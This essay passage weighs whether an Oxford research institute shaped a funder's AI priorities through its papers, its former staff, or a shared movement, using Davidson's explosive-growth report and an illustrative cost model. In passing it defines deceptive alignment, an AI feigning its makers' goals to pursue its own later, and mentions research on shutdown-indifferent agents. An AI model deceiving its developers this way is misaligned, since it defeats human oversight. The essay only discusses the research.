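Papers should be judged by the same tests as careers. The best evidence that the funder used an institute paper on AI is *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report Davidson (2021) wrote while working for the funder. He asked whether the world economy might grow by more than 30 percent a year at some point before 2100, about ten times as fast as now.

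The funder had a practical reason to ask, because another of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, had put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about 80 percent. She defined transformative AI as AI that makes the economy grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. If there were strong economic reasons to expect 3 percent growth for the rest of the century, her forecast would have to be wrong.

Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, had just reviewed economists' models of the subject. Philip Trammell was at the institute, which published the review as a working paper, and Anton Korinek was at the University of Virginia. Davidson refers readers to their analysis of several models, including a careful treatment of one much like a model he uses himself. A central part of that model is a formula for combining machines and workers:

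$$F = \left(\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

*K* is capital (including machines and AI systems), *L* is human labour, and *α* sets the weight on capital. The important term is *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily machines can replace workers.

To see why it matters, hold labour at 1 and give capital and labour equal weight. These figures are only an illustration:

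| Capital | Output if *σ* is 0.5 | Output if *σ* is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | about 30 |
| 10,000 | just under 2 | about 2,550 |

When *σ* is 0.5, extra machines soon add almost nothing without more people to work with them, and output never reaches 2. Output has a limit whenever *σ* is below 1, but the limit rises as *σ* approaches 1. When *σ* is above 1, more machines can raise output without limit. The economy can then reinvest its output in more machines, and under the usual assumptions about production and technology, growth keeps speeding up. AI that could do almost any human job might push *σ* above 1.

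In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, Davidson (2021) estimates at least a 10 percent chance of explosive growth this century. He writes that the research is relevant to how much the funder should prioritize AI risk compared with its other causes. The report is therefore a clear case of someone at the funder using an institute paper while thinking about AI priorities.

Davidson's use of the review is better evidence of influence on content than any of the eight careers except MacAskill's. He cites particular sections and, in a note, credits the review with an insight. He also used it for its intended purpose of comparing models of growth under AI.

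The other two tests are less favourable. The funder had by then prioritised AI risk for six years. Karnofsky had prompted the investigation, so Davidson would have searched the economics literature on growth even without the institute's review. Many of the models he relies on come from other economists, and one comes from David Roodman, a colleague at the funder. Without the review, his work might have taken longer and covered fewer models, but he would probably have reached a similar conclusion.

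Davidson's report drew on personal help as well as the paper. Trammell and Korinek both reviewed drafts in depth, and Davidson thanks Trammell separately for suggesting a distinction. A month before the report came out, Hear This Idea's *Phil Trammell on Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2021) introduced Trammell as an Oxford graduate student and a research associate at the institute. The funder had his help without employing him, so a list of career moves would not include it. The manufacturers in Walsh's survey learned from researchers through similar informal exchange.

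In the only other known case of a funder using the institute's research without hiring the researcher, Founders Pledge reportedly started the Patient Philanthropy Fund because of work on when to give. The fund's timing and content fit that account well, but the fund does not directly concern AI, and the evidence comes from the researcher's side.

No known public document from an AI company passes the same test. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* comes close, but Anthropic had hired one of its authors, so the report's influence there is hard to separate from his. Companies rarely publish what they read when making decisions, so the lack of such a document is weak evidence against the influence of papers.

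Writing from the funder also reached the institute. The Global Priorities Institute's agenda on AI cites Cotra's work on deceptive alignment, in which an AI system pretends to have the goals its makers want so that it can pursue its own goals later. When the funder and the institute use the same idea, the institute may have borrowed it from the funder.

### A worked example

The effect of one former fellow on a funder's spending depends on three quantities:

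$$\text{effect} = M \times s \times r$$

*M* is the money the fellow directs in a year, and *s* is the share they direct differently because of their training at the institute. The chance *r* is the probability that the person who would otherwise have had the job would have chosen differently from the fellow in those cases. If that person would have made the same choices, the institute had no effect on where the money went, however much the fellow learned there.

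All the numbers in the next table are invented. The low and middle amounts of money roughly match what Coefficient Giving has said about its grantmakers, but nobody has measured the other two quantities.

| Case | Money steered in a year | Share changed by training | Chance that the replacement would differ | Effect in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $10 million | 2% | 20% | $40,000 |
| Middle | $50 million | 10% | 50% | $2.5 million |
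| High | $200 million | 25% | 80% | $40 million |

The high estimate is 1,000 times the low one, though no single number in either row is absurd. Better salary records or job titles would help narrow the range for money but not for the other two columns, which together account for a 50-fold difference.

The same method works for a paper. Suppose a funder spends $350 million a year on AI safety, a paper changes where 1 percent of it goes, and there is a 30 percent chance that the funder would not have made the same choices without it. The paper's effect is then $1.05 million a year, less than half that of the fellow in the middle row. If the share is 3 percent, the paper's effect is $3.15 million a year, which is more than the fellow's, and the two are equal at about 2.4 percent.

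Whether the person or the paper had more influence depends on the difference between a 1 percent change and a 3 percent change. No outsider could tell the two apart, and the funder's own staff would probably struggle to as well.

Papers can also reduce the measured effect of people. A replacement who has read the institute's work is more likely to make the same choices as the former fellow, which lowers *r* and makes the fellow seem to matter less. If everyone in a movement read the same articles and attended the same conferences, that would lower *r* in the same way.

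The method also measures money moved rather than good done, so a fellow who steers $2.5 million towards a worse project counts as much as one who steers it towards a better one. It does not suit people who don't hand out money, either. Bales and Butlin, for example, might change how a company trains or treats its AI systems, which has no obvious dollar value.

### The case for people

Decisions at the main funder depend heavily on individuals. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that it had designed its process to give great weight to the views of its leaders and program officers. It has made recent grants quickly, which leaves even more to individual judgment. In such an organization, who holds a job can affect decisions more than which papers they read.

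Someone with ties to the institute now oversees the funder's AI work, and a former assistant director helps run its technical AI safety grants. Even a small difference in how they judge proposals could redirect a lot of money. Unlike a paper, they can also apply what they know to questions that nobody at the institute wrote about.

But this argument shows the power of the jobs rather than the influence of the institute. Peter Favaloro and Alexander Berger, for example, hold equal or more senior posts in the funder's AI work, and neither is known to have been on the institute's staff. If people with different histories end up in the same jobs and make similar decisions, the years in Oxford may have had little effect on AI priorities. Anyone who argues that people carried more influence than papers would need an example of a choice that former fellows made and their colleagues would not have.

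### The case for papers

A paper can reach many readers at once, most of whom will never work at the institute. Davidson used the growth review without becoming Trammell's colleague, and university courses also used the institute's papers. The review was revised after 2021, and a later version, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023), concludes that fully automating production would dramatically raise the growth rate, while automating research might not do so by itself. A company or government could use that distinction without knowing where it came from.

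Papers may need more time to have influence. Most of the institute's philosophy papers on AI risk date from 2024 or 2025, and an official might still read one in 2030 and act on it. Anyone can already look up where former staff went to work, so any comparison made in 2026 is biased towards people.

However, in the one good example of a funder using an institute paper on AI, the paper's authors also helped personally, and the paper supported a priority the funder already had. It is hard to find a decision about AI that would clearly have gone the other way without an institute publication. One might emerge with time, but that possibility is not evidence that the papers had influence.

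### One movement and one funder

A third explanation is that the institute and the funder both cared about AI because of something that predated both the papers and the career moves. The people who told Karnofsky about AI risk in 2007 also pointed him to Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk was the most promising way to do good. The institute later hired people who took that argument seriously, with money from a funder that had come to do so too.

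Effective altruism was already central to work on AI risk before the institute existed. In 2016, Karnofsky wrote in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that most of the few organizations working to reduce these risks had links to the movement. Some of the same people stayed involved for years. Carl Shulman, whose ideas Karnofsky encountered early on, reviewed drafts of Davidson's report in 2021. Nick Beckstead, whose doctoral thesis contained the main ideas of an institute paper, commented on the same report.

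This explanation makes three predictions that the other two don't. The funder should have taken up AI before the institute could influence that choice, and it did. People from the movement who never worked at the institute should have reached similar jobs, as Luke Muehlhauser did. The institute might have turned to AI only after its funder, and it named AI as a focus area about eight years after the funder took it up. These facts would be surprising if the institute had been the main source of the funder's interest.

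A common cause therefore best explains why both organizations gave AI a high priority at all. It could also make people and papers look influential when they aren't. Suppose the movement persuades a student that AI is important, and the student joins the institute, writes a paper about AI and then takes a job at the funder. The student's colleagues there already agree with the paper because the same movement persuaded them years earlier. Someone who doesn't know this history might wrongly credit the paper or the move for their agreement.

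The best objection is that belonging to the same movement does not determine what people think. Karnofsky had known its arguments about AI for several years before he accepted them, and David Thorstad still rejects many of them after working at the institute. A shared concern about AI also does not lead directly to Elliott Thornley's proposal for agents that have no preference about when people shut them down. The proposal took years to work out, and the institute paid for part of that time.

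The movement also kept changing after 2018, partly because of the institute. MacAskill wrote *What We Owe the Future* while he was there, and the institute's talks and papers were meant for donors in the movement as well as academics. A student who came to effective altruism in 2022 might have learned about AI from people the institute had taught. The common cause would then include some of the institute's influence.

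Such influence is more likely to show up in narrow choices than in the broad decision to fund AI safety. If a company offered to pay its models for admitting to bad goals, and its staff cited Thornley and MacAskill's article on risk-averse AI, that would be fairly specific evidence. The credit would still be hard to divide, because Thornley and MacAskill wrote the article after the institute closed, when one worked for an organization that advises AI companies and the other for universities.
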